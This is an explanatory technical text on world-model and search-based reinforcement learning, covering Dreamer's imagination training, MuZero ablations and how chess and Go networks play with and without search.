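Fifteen steps are too few to show the full consequences of most actions. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so if rewards arrived evenly, about 96% of the return would lie beyond the end of a rollout. The critic estimates this part. Dreamer combines the critic's estimates with the imagined rewards in a quantity called the λ-return, which it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

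Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ · [(1 − λ) · vₜ₊₁ + λ · Rₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the last imagined state, R is simply the critic's value. The setting λ decides how much to trust the rest of the rollout compared with the critic's estimate for the next state. Dreamer sets it to 0.95. (The DreamerV3 paper prints vₜ where this formula has vₜ₊₁. The form here follows the definition in *Dream to Control*.)

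Suppose the agent from the earlier sections imagines going right at the fork, through rooms B and C, and out of the exit with its reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the critic, still early in its training, values B at 6 and C at 8. The episode ends at the exit, so c is 0 there:

from C: R = 10

from B: R = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 10) = 8.91

from the fork: R = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 8.91) ≈ 7.89

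The correct value is 8.1. With λ = 0, the fork's estimate would depend only on the critic's value for B, giving 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The tabular Dyna-Q example needed three updates in the right order before the reward at the exit affected the fork, but here a single rollout is enough. If the rollout stopped at C, the calculation would start from the critic's 8 instead of the real 10, and the fork's estimate would be 6.43.

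Setting λ to 1 would give exactly 8.1 in this example, where nothing is random. In most environments, random events and actions make a single rollout's total noisy. The critic's estimate is less noisy but may be consistently wrong. The λ-return is a weighted average of estimates that use the rollout's rewards for one step, two steps and so on, and the critic's estimate after that. With λ = 0.95 and 15 steps, the estimate that uses the whole rollout gets 49% of the weight.

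Training then moves the critic's prediction for each imagined state towards that state's λ-return. The first Dreamer minimizes the squared error between the two. DreamerV3's critic instead predicts a probability distribution over possible returns, using intervals that widen exponentially, so the same network settings can handle returns of 1 and 100,000.

### How the actor's update changed

The first Dreamer improves its actor by calculating derivatives through the world model. Every part of a rollout is a neural network, so the training program can compute how a slightly different action would change the next state, the later rewards and the critic's values. It then adjusts the actor to raise the λ-returns, keeping the world model fixed. This requires the model to predict accurately both the outcome of an action and the effects of small changes to that action.

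DreamerV2 changed the random part of the internal state from continuous numbers to categories and surpassed human performance on Atari games (*MuDreamer*, 2024).

DreamerV3 trains its actor with Reinforce, a method that needs only the sampled actions and their returns. For each imagined step, it maximizes

(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) · log π(aₜ | sₜ) + η · H

The first factor is a fixed number that measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. If the critic values the fork at 5, going right turns out 2.89 better, so the update makes it more likely. A rollout to the left with a return of 3.6 turns out 1.4 worse, so the update makes going left less likely. H is the randomness of the policy, which the update rewards with a small weight, η = 0.0003, to encourage exploration. S is the range of recent returns, leaving out the top and bottom 5%. Dividing by S lets the same η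 work in games with very different scores. Dreamer doesn't scale up returns when their range is below 1, because that would amplify noise when rewards are rare.

Dreamer 4 goes further and uses only the sign of the advantage, ignoring its size, in a policy update called PMPO (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The advantages of 2.89 and −1.4 count only as "better" and "worse", and the two groups of actions have equal total influence. This keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating when the policy trains on many tasks at once. The update also penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy that imitates human players. This penalty resembles the one that Grill and colleagues found in tree search.

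### What runs when the agent acts

When DreamerV3 acts, its encoder and memory network turn the latest observation into an internal state, and the actor samples an action based on that state. DreamerV3 does not use the critic, decoder or reward predictor to choose the action, and it does not simulate the outcomes of alternatives. Hafner and colleagues describe this as selecting actions "without lookahead".

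The finished agent therefore still uses the world model for perception and memory. A developer could delete the decoder and critic without changing the agent's behaviour, but not the encoder or the memory network. Another world model, even a more accurate one, would probably represent the same situation with different numbers, which this actor has not learned to interpret.

### Dreamer compared with PlaNet

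*Dream to Control* provides the closest comparison between storing a policy and planning at each step, because the two agents share a type of world model. Hafner and colleagues trained both agents from camera images on 20 simulated control tasks, for 5 million simulator steps each. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 945 | 962 |
| Finger: spin an object | 495 | 499 |
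| Cheetah: run | 496 | 895 |
| Hopper: stand | 6 | 924 |
| Cart-pole: swing up, rare rewards | 1 | 812 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 333 | 823 |

Dreamer scored higher on every task. Its average score also beat the 786 that D4PG, an agent with no world model, reached after 100 million steps.

Much of Dreamer's advantage over PlaNet comes from its critic, which PlaNet lacks, so these results do not show that a stored policy is better than a search. Hafner and colleagues also trained an actor without a critic. Like PlaNet, it counted only rewards within the horizon, and both did well on tasks that mainly require quick reactions, such as walking, and poorly on tasks where actions are rewarded much later, such as the hopper.

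The comparison's settings also put PlaNet at a disadvantage. Its original tests used a different number of simulator steps per action for each task, while this comparison used two for every task. PlaNet scored 496 on the cheetah task, below the 662 it had reached in its own paper with a fifth of the experience.

A fairer comparison would give the planner a value function too, as TD-MPC2 does. TD-MPC2 did better than DreamerV3 overall in its developers' tests. But Hafner and colleagues ran its official code on 20 tasks and found that the two performed equally well when given the robot's sensor readings, while DreamerV3 did better when given images. When both agents have a learned value function, neither approach has a clear advantage in continuous control.

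### DreamerV3: one configuration for many tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains without changing its settings, training each agent on a single graphics processor. On 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of experience per game, DreamerV3 did better overall than MuZero with a fraction of the computing power.

Results vary widely between games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists Asterix scores of 879,375 for MuZero and 441,763 for DreamerV3. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored zero and DreamerV3 scored 1,852. However, PPO, a standard method without a world model, scored 2,368 there, so imagination does not explain DreamerV3's lead over MuZero. With only two hours of experience per game, EfficientZero, which uses tree search, did best. Hafner and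 colleagues note that it also restarted levels early, which makes its scores hard to compare with others.

DreamerV3 also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. A player has to obtain eleven other items first, including wood, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, and experienced players need about 20 minutes. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode. In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. Agents trained with the compared methods found none. At the end of training, the DreamerV3 agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

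The researchers made the game easier by letting the agent craft an item with a single command and break blocks within a few steps. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy that chooses randomly among 25 actions would hold the button for 400 steps with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

Larger networks improved DreamerV3's scores and reduced the real experience it needed. Training more often on each stored step also improved scores. A developer can therefore use more computation for background planning so that the agent needs less real experience, just as a developer of a search-based agent can use more computation on each move.

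### Dreamer 4: learning without acting

Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of recordings, 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, and does not act in the game during training. Hafner and colleagues replaced the recurrent world model with a 2-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models.

Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict the recordings. The second adds a policy that imitates the contractors and a network that predicts rewards. In the third, the policy improves through reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded situation. The transformer stays frozen, and only the small policy and value networks attached to it change. Because the policy and the world model share the transformer, the policy can use everything it computes about the scene, but the transformer's predictions depend only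 on the actions and not on the current task.

In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, obtained the pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4's own policy before the imagination phase also did worse, especially on harder items, and took longer to reach them. The two versions share a world model and recordings, so comparing them isolates what learning in imagination adds to imitation.

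Dreamer 4's 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. Dreamer 4 used an ordinary mouse and keyboard and did not have DreamerV3's faster block breaking, but it had twice as much time per episode and a fixed sequence of instructions for which item to pursue next.

### Imagination training in 2026

Researchers have begun to apply the method to vision-language models, which are large pretrained networks that process images and text. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, with 3 billion parameters, as both the world model and the policy. The system, DWELL, keeps the pretrained network frozen and adds two small sets of trainable weights, one for predicting and one for acting. It predicts future internal states without reconstructing images, and it trains the policy with PPO on imagined rollouts.

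Imagination helped DWELL overall, but not in every environment. Across five environments, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated household tasks, DWELL reports an average success rate of 38%, or about 36% after correcting one of its averages that does not match the individual results printed beside it. GRPO, the best method without a world model, reached 28% with the same pretrained network and the same amount of real interaction. DWELL had its largest advantage in Sokoban, with 53% to GRPO's 21%, but GRPO was far better at navigation, with 73% to DWELL's 39%.

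One kind of world model can serve both styles of planning. Li and colleagues used a normalizing-flow model for search in Flappy Bird. They trained another on recorded games of Atari Boxing and used it to improve a policy in imagination. The policy started by imitating the recordings and improved on that starting version in all three runs, although the opponent often moved at random.

### How a policy can exploit errors in its model

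An actor trained in imagination learns to do whatever the model predicts will go well, even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model of the corridor was not trained on any data about the back wall of room A and wrongly predicts a reward of 20 for walking into it. At the fork, going left and hitting the wall then appears to be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 8.1 for going right. The actor learns to hit the wall, its imagined returns rise, and its real returns fall to zero.

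A planner that searches before each action would make the same mistake with the same model. But once the model is corrected, the planner's decisions improve immediately, whereas the stored policy needs more training. Li, Bai and colleagues explain that learning also makes such errors more likely to matter, because each policy update can lead the agent to states and actions that are rare in the model's training data. Wrong predictions there then distort the next update.

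Short rollouts limit how far an error can grow. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so mistakes accumulate. Zidan and colleagues list this among the persistent problems of world models. If each imagined step had a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, 74% of 15-step rollouts would avoid such an error, but only about 0.1% of 333-step rollouts would. Dreamer also starts every rollout from a situation that really occurred, so the model has data about each starting point.

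A short rollout still depends on the critic's value estimate for its last state, and the critic also learns from imagined returns. If the critic overestimates a state's value, the error can spread to earlier states. DreamerV3 therefore also trains the critic on stored sequences with their real rewards, which get 0.3 times the weight of imagined ones.

New experience corrects the errors that the policy exploits. When the real agent walks into the wall, it receives no reward and stores the result. After training on this result, the model no longer predicts a reward there, and the actor learns to go right again. This works well for overly optimistic predictions, because the policy goes where the model predicts high rewards. Overly pessimistic predictions are harder to correct, since the agent has little reason to visit places where the model predicts low rewards. It then needs some randomness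 in its actions to discover the mistake.

Dreamer 4 collects no new data, so it cannot correct its model this way and relies on other safeguards. The penalty for moving away from the imitation policy keeps the learned policy near behaviour that the recordings cover. In the later training phases, half of the sequences show a player completing a task. The researchers exclude these when training the model's predictions, because seeing so many successes would make the model predict success too often. During rollouts they also add a little noise to the model's earlier predictions, which makes the later ones less sensitive to small errors.

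Other methods try to detect unreliable predictions. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Infoprop cuts a rollout short when the model's errors have destroyed too much information, and WIMLE gives more weight to imagined experience that the model predicts with high confidence.

These safeguards do not give the model information it lacks. Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason. A policy trained in such a model cannot reliably learn to plan around an object it saw a minute ago. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding long-term memory and a small amount of corrective experience from the real game.

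## How well do game-playing networks play with the search switched off?

The policy networks that AlphaZero and MuZero train on their own searches can play without search. The network processes the position once, and the program plays the move with the highest probability. Comparing this raw policy with the full program estimates how much of the search's benefit the network has learned. In Go and chess, the best raw policies are strong players but much weaker than the same networks with search.

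### AlphaGo Zero

Researchers usually measure playing strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from game results. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, and only if both players belong to the same pool of opponents. For a player rated D points above another, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%.

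*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself. The program was rated 5,185 with search and 5 seconds per move, and 3,055 with its network alone. That gap of 2,130 points would imply that the raw network wins about one game in 211,000. These exact odds are unreliable because nobody could play enough games to check them, and the rating program infers such a large gap from players of intermediate strength. The formula is more accurate for smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, predicts a score of 87%, and it won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with more time per move.

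AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, searched on 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144. The raw network's expected score against it is 37%. Two years of better training had therefore put almost all the strength of a large search into one pass through a network. The raw network's expected score is only 2% against AlphaGo Lee, which beat the world-class professional Lee Sedol in 2016 and was rated 3,739.

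### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

AlphaGo Zero's network and search improved together. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead tried to store the results of a finished program. The program was Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which examines huge numbers of move sequences. They ran it for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations of moves in about 530 million positions and would have taken a single processor 24 years.

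The largest network trained on this data was a transformer with 270 million parameters. Given a position and one legal move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of Stockfish's estimated chance of winning. The program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. Memorization can't explain its results, because almost every chess game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions used for testing were in the training set.

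Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design:

| Tournament Elo | Policy alone | Choosing by value | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | – | 2299 | – |
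| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero's policy without search has an expected score of 2% against the same network with 400 simulations. The equivalent figure for Leela is 4%. The transformer is 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, which gives it an expected score of 9%.

Training on more accurate Stockfish evaluations might not have helped much. In a smaller experiment with 9-million-parameter networks, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move, and the share of puzzles the network solved hardly changed (84.0% before and 83.3% after). Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. Their tournament ratings were 2025 with 9 million parameters, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million.

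AlphaZero's rating without search is low partly because its network is small. It has only 27.6 million parameters, because a search has to call it hundreds of times per move. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) used two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, to derive the best network size for a given amount of training. If the same rule holds in chess and Go, AlphaZero's developers could have used networks up to 100 times larger and got a stronger player from the same training compute. The paper adds that small networks still make sense when each move has a time limit. A developer who plans to play without search has no such reason to keep the network small.

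### Choosing by value looks one move ahead

The table's two search-free columns describe different procedures. The policy ranks all moves in one pass, but the value network rates only one position at a time. To choose a move with the value network, the program uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move, runs the network on each position, and plays the move that leads to the one rated worst for the opponent. This is decision-time planning with a perfect model and a depth of one move.

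The transformer receives the move as part of its input, so its program doesn't have to construct the next position. The program still compares the legal moves one by one, using a list it gets from the rules. The network can't supply this list because it was trained only on legal moves, and its outputs for illegal ones are arbitrary. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose among all conceivable moves in 1,000 opening positions, its choice was never legal.

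Using this one-move lookahead to choose moves by value instead of policy raised AlphaZero's rating by 215 points and Leela's by 126. The lookahead takes about 30 network passes per move, one for each legal move in a typical position. On one chip, Leela's policy took 4 milliseconds per move and its value network took 117, as long as a complete search with 400 simulations. The value network was this slow because the program evaluated the legal moves one at a time, while a search can usually process several positions together.

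### Why the same transformer scored 2895 against humans

On Lichess, the 270-million-parameter transformer reached a rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against humans and 2299 in 228 games played almost entirely against other programs. Its tournament rating is also 2299 because the researchers set the tournament's scale to match. The 2895 and 2299 ratings do not belong to a single scale, because the rating formula would then predict that the network scores 97% against itself.

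Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations, which they did not test. Humans and programs on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two groups' ratings may no longer be on the same scale. Programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do. Humans also tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on, so the transformer has to finish won games, which it has trouble doing. Its training data gave every move that leads to a forced checkmate the same value, 100%, whether the mate was three moves away or ten. Because the transformer has no memory of its earlier moves, it can switch from one winning plan to another until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn.

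To help the transformer finish won games on Lichess, the researchers let it use Stockfish's search. When the transformer gave each of its five best moves a win probability above 99% and Stockfish did too, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect play that sometimes used search.

The ratings differ again in another pool. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows written instructions about playing style, rated the three transformers in games against Stockfish. The smallest scored 2403, the 136-million-parameter network 2584, and the largest, at twice that size, 2505, so the order changed too.

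### Chessformer: stronger play from one pass

The developers of Leela Chess Zero soon responded with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which tested their own networks on Lichess puzzles. To solve a puzzle, a player must find every move of a winning sequence. Their newest network's policy, which ran once per move, solved more of the hard puzzles than DeepMind's transformer, which evaluated every legal move.

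*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind this kind of network and tests a version with 191 million parameters. DeepMind's transformer reads the board as a line of text, so opposite corners are far apart in the text even though a bishop can move between them. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and learns which squares are relevant to each other in the current position. It learned from recorded games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes per move. Its training used the same policy and value targets as MuZero in board games.

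The researchers held a new tournament and fixed DeepMind's largest transformer at its old rating of 2299. The opponents were different, so these ratings cannot be compared with those in the previous table:

| Player | Elo in the Chessformer tournament | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value | 2466 | 152 |
| DeepMind's transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 427 |
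| Older Leela network, policy | 2096 | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, value | 2168 | 249 |

Chessformer's policy has an expected score of 61% against DeepMind's transformer and uses one fifty-sixth of the computation. Looking one move ahead and choosing the move with the best value adds 92 rating points to Chessformer's policy but takes 20 times as much computation. That multiple rests on the researchers' cautious assumption of 20 legal moves per position. The better network therefore gained almost as much over the transformer as looking one move ahead gained over Chessformer's policy, with far less computation.

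The tournament did not include Chessformer with search, so it does not measure how much search improves the network's play. Monroe and colleagues did compare Chessformer with the older network inside the full Leela program, where Chessformer scored 65% to 66% with search. Based on the two policies' ratings, it would be expected to score 83% without search. Search seems to correct some of the weaker network's mistakes, although about half of the games with search were draws, which also pulls the score towards 50%.

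### Training a network to play without search

Chessformer's policy predicts what a search would do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that this is the wrong target for a player that will never search. A sacrifice that needs five exact follow-up moves to win may be right for a program that can search for them but wrong for one that can't. The training positions are also unsuitable because they come from games between searching players, while a raw policy makes different mistakes and reaches positions that are rarer in the data.

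Their remedy was to take the released Chessformer and train it further on games in which it played itself without search. After each move, the training program calculates

advantage = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player whose turn it is. In the new position s′ it is the opponent's turn, so the expected score for the player who just moved is 1 − v(s′). If that player's expected score was 0.50 before the move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the advantage is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and training makes the move more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from assigning very low probability to moves that the original network considered likely.

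After 2,000 updates, the gain in strength was small. Miłosz and colleagues tried several training methods, including a common one that rewards randomness in the policy. As a control, they also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions:

| Version of Chessformer | Puzzles solved | Elo compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 0 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.7% | +16.6 |
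| Self-play with a reward for randomness | 94.9% | −5.8 |
| Training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

The highest-rated version scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. This probably overstates the improvement, because that version was the best of many. Imitating a search may not have held Chessformer back much, or 2,000 updates may have been too few to show that it had.

Puzzle scores alone are poor evidence that a network plays as well as a system that searches. The control solved the most puzzles but scored only 22% against the original network. A puzzle always contains a winning sequence, but most positions in a real game don't, and the control had stopped learning from positions like those in its own games. In the earlier tournament, DeepMind's transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, yet AlphaZero was rated 171 points higher.

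Miłosz and colleagues also object to calling these networks grandmasters, the highest title in chess. They prefer "master", which fits the evidence better. Ruoss and colleagues applied "grandmaster" to their network because of its 2895 rating against humans, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the released Chessformer. The evidence comes from fast online games and from tournaments between programs. A player's online rating is usually higher than their rating from face-to-face play, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow pace of classical tournaments. The only reported games against a human outside Lichess are five against one player rated 2100.

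### How much training can replace a search?

A developer who wants a stronger player can train the network for longer or search more on each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search can substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes and saved 2,800 versions of them at different points in training. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised a player's rating by about 500 points, until the player approached perfect play.

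On a 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 node per move to 512. To keep the same strength, a player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute. If T is the training compute and S the search compute per move, then

S₂ = S₁ / 15^(log₁₀(T₂/T₁))

Suppose a player searches 64 nodes per move, and training it ten times as much lets it play equally well with one-fifteenth of the search compute. If its network stays the same size, search compute is proportional to the number of nodes, so the player then needs 64 / 15 ≈ 4 nodes per move. To play equally well from the raw policy, which uses only one node, it needs 10^(log 64 / log 15) ≈ 34 times the original training.

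As with the fork in the corridor, the extra training saves computation overall only after enough decisions. If the original training took as much computation as 1 billion passes through the network, the additional training takes about 33 billion. The raw policy saves 63 passes per move, so it makes up for the additional training after about 530 million moves. A program that plays a few thousand games would do better to keep the search, unless it has to answer faster than a search allows.

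Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across every position the player might meet. Iterative and amortized methods differ in the same way.

The rate of 10 to 15 comes from one small game, which a network can learn to play perfectly, and from searches of at most 512 nodes, so it would be wrong to use it to calculate how much more training AlphaGo Zero's raw network needed. The effect of training alone appears more general. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Elo also grows with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

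Newer measurements in chess cover the effect of search on a fixed network. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. He then rated it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo on Braun's Stockfish 13 scale | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
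| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches provide half of the total gain, and each further tenfold increase adds less. A program therefore loses a lot of strength when a small search is removed, but fairly little when a very large one is cut to a tenth. Braun tested a single finished network, so his results don't show how much training could replace a given amount of search. Measuring that would require the same test on networks with different amounts of training.

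A better-trained network without search can match a network that searches if the searching network is weak enough. *CHSM8* reports that the ChessLFM network gained about 310 points from search, which made each move take 30 times as long. Three CHSM8 networks, each using one pass per move, scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with its search on.

### What a single pass still misses

Checkmate puzzles give a more exact picture of what these networks have absorbed, because the number of moves to mate is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer's policy on forced mates of different lengths, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate:

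| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one pass per move | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer puzzles partly because they offer more chances to go wrong, and partly because it judges a single move less reliably when the reason for the move lies further ahead. A correct first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four. The network solves 58.0% of mates in five and 77.2% of mates in four, so if the remaining puzzles are about as hard as the other mates in four, it finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same estimate gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. A search can follow the moves to the end and confirm the mate with the rules of the game.

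Rare errors remain even in the shortest puzzles. Lin and colleagues found a position in which Chessformer gave 28.8% probability to a queen move that is immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture that only gives check. Searching one move ahead would have revealed the checkmate.

In 71% of the 6,840 puzzle positions where the network's first choice was wrong, its second choice was correct. Further training by self-play corrected some of these errors, but none of the 390 in which the network had given the right move a probability below 5%. The network usually ranks the right move near the top, which helps explain why even a small search adds so much strength, since a search needs only a few simulations to compare the leading candidates. Moves ranked near the bottom are a problem for search as well as for further training, because a search guided by the same probabilities may never try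 them.

These networks have learned to judge well which moves deserve attention, and that is often enough for short tactics. They choose less reliably between close candidates when the difference appears only several moves later. The strongest chess programs still combine a network with search. Leela, using Chessformer as its network and with search switched on, beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a knockout tournament of 32 programs.

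## Is search more useful during training or at the moment of acting?

During training, MuZero's search chooses the moves, which determine the situations the agent learns from, and produces the targets for the policy network. After training, the search only chooses moves. Switching it off at that point eliminates nearly all the computation per move. In most tasks where researchers have tried this with MuZero, the policy alone keeps most of the agent's performance. Go is an exception, and researchers have recently found others in robot control.

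### MuZero's own tests

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents different amounts of search. The Go agent, whose searches in training took about 0.1 seconds, kept improving as its search time rose to 10 seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which had the same search time but used the real rules. In Atari, where training used 50 simulations, scores rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell a little. The policy also played well without search.

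Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Training checks the model's predictions over only five steps, so a long search can depend on predictions further ahead than training tested. The policy may also have less left to learn from search in Atari, since even a perfect search can't improve on a policy that already picks the best action.

Another experiment varied the number of simulations per move during training on Ms. Pacman. An agent trained with six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, still learned an effective policy, but agents trained with more scored much higher. All of them used 50 simulations when tested, so the differences came from training.

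In another test, the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which uses no search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This comparison overstates what search adds to training, because the Q-learning agent also had no search when it played.

### Five versions of one agent

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses of search. They trained five versions of MuZero on eight tasks, and scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full agent:

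| Version | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one-step lookahead | policy | policy | 46.7 |
| Learn | full search | policy | policy | 68.5 |
| Data | one-step lookahead | full search | policy | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | full search | full search | policy | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100 |

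Using search in training to produce both better targets and better data raises the median by 43.6 points, and using it at test time adds 9.7. Each training use contributes about 20 points alone, and their benefits roughly add up. Search during play takes the agent to situations its policy would seldom reach, so the network learns from a more useful set of states.

The medians hide large differences between tasks. Minipacman is a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, and Acrobot is a double pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance:

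| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Humanoid: stand | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Cheetah: run | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Hero (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |

Without search at test time, the agent loses two thirds of its score in Acrobot and almost half in Go. In Go, it wins 40% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, compared with 72% for full MuZero. The mean of the last column is 81, so by that measure search at test time adds 19 points, about twice as many as by the median.

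Playing Go well depends on calculating the opponent's replies exactly, which a single pass through a network does less reliably than search. Acrobot gives no reward until the pendulum is nearly upright, and the Learn version of the agent never got any. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the agent's model to reconstruct observations, the agent got some reward, so a poor model was at least part of the problem. Balancing the pendulum also leaves little room for error, which may be why search still helps the trained agent.

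In Sokoban, the Data version solved essentially no puzzles, even though a search chose its moves during training. The good experience this produced was not enough there without training targets based on more than one step ahead.

### How much search does training need?

Hamrick and colleagues next limited the depth of search during training, keeping the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policies without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Training with trees only two steps deep produced reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees produced better ones in both.

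Shallow search trees can work because training repeats them many times. In the corridor example, one-step updates eventually carried the reward of 10 from the exit back to the fork. Likewise, a two-step search ends in a value estimate that earlier training has improved, so the network can learn about distant rewards even if no single search reaches them.

In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse, possibly because MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action while the ghosts move partly at random. A long prediction is therefore unlikely to match what actually happens. The study did not test this explanation.

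The number of simulations mattered more than search depth. Every task needed some search in training, but two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. In many tasks, too many simulations made the trained policy worse. These tests used a calculated target, similar to the one Grill and colleagues proposed, instead of visit counts.

When total computation is fixed, searching more on each training move also means that the agent can play fewer moves and update its network less often. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off with AlphaZero on a 9×9 Go board. After 800 million simulated moves, the raw policy won 8% of games against a fixed opponent if training had used 2 simulations per move, 69% with 8, and 15% with 64. With six times the budget, the policy trained with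 64 simulations won 72% of games, and the one trained with 16 won 89%.

### Why more search can make a trained agent worse

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman, and the median score across tasks was 4.7 points below the normal agent's. Errors in the learned model could explain this decline, so they repeated the test with the real simulator. The median gain over the normal agent was still only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the search could use information from the simulator that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

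The researchers then replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Scores fell sharply, even with the real simulator. Since the simulator makes no prediction errors, the drop must have come from the learned value function and how the new planner used it.

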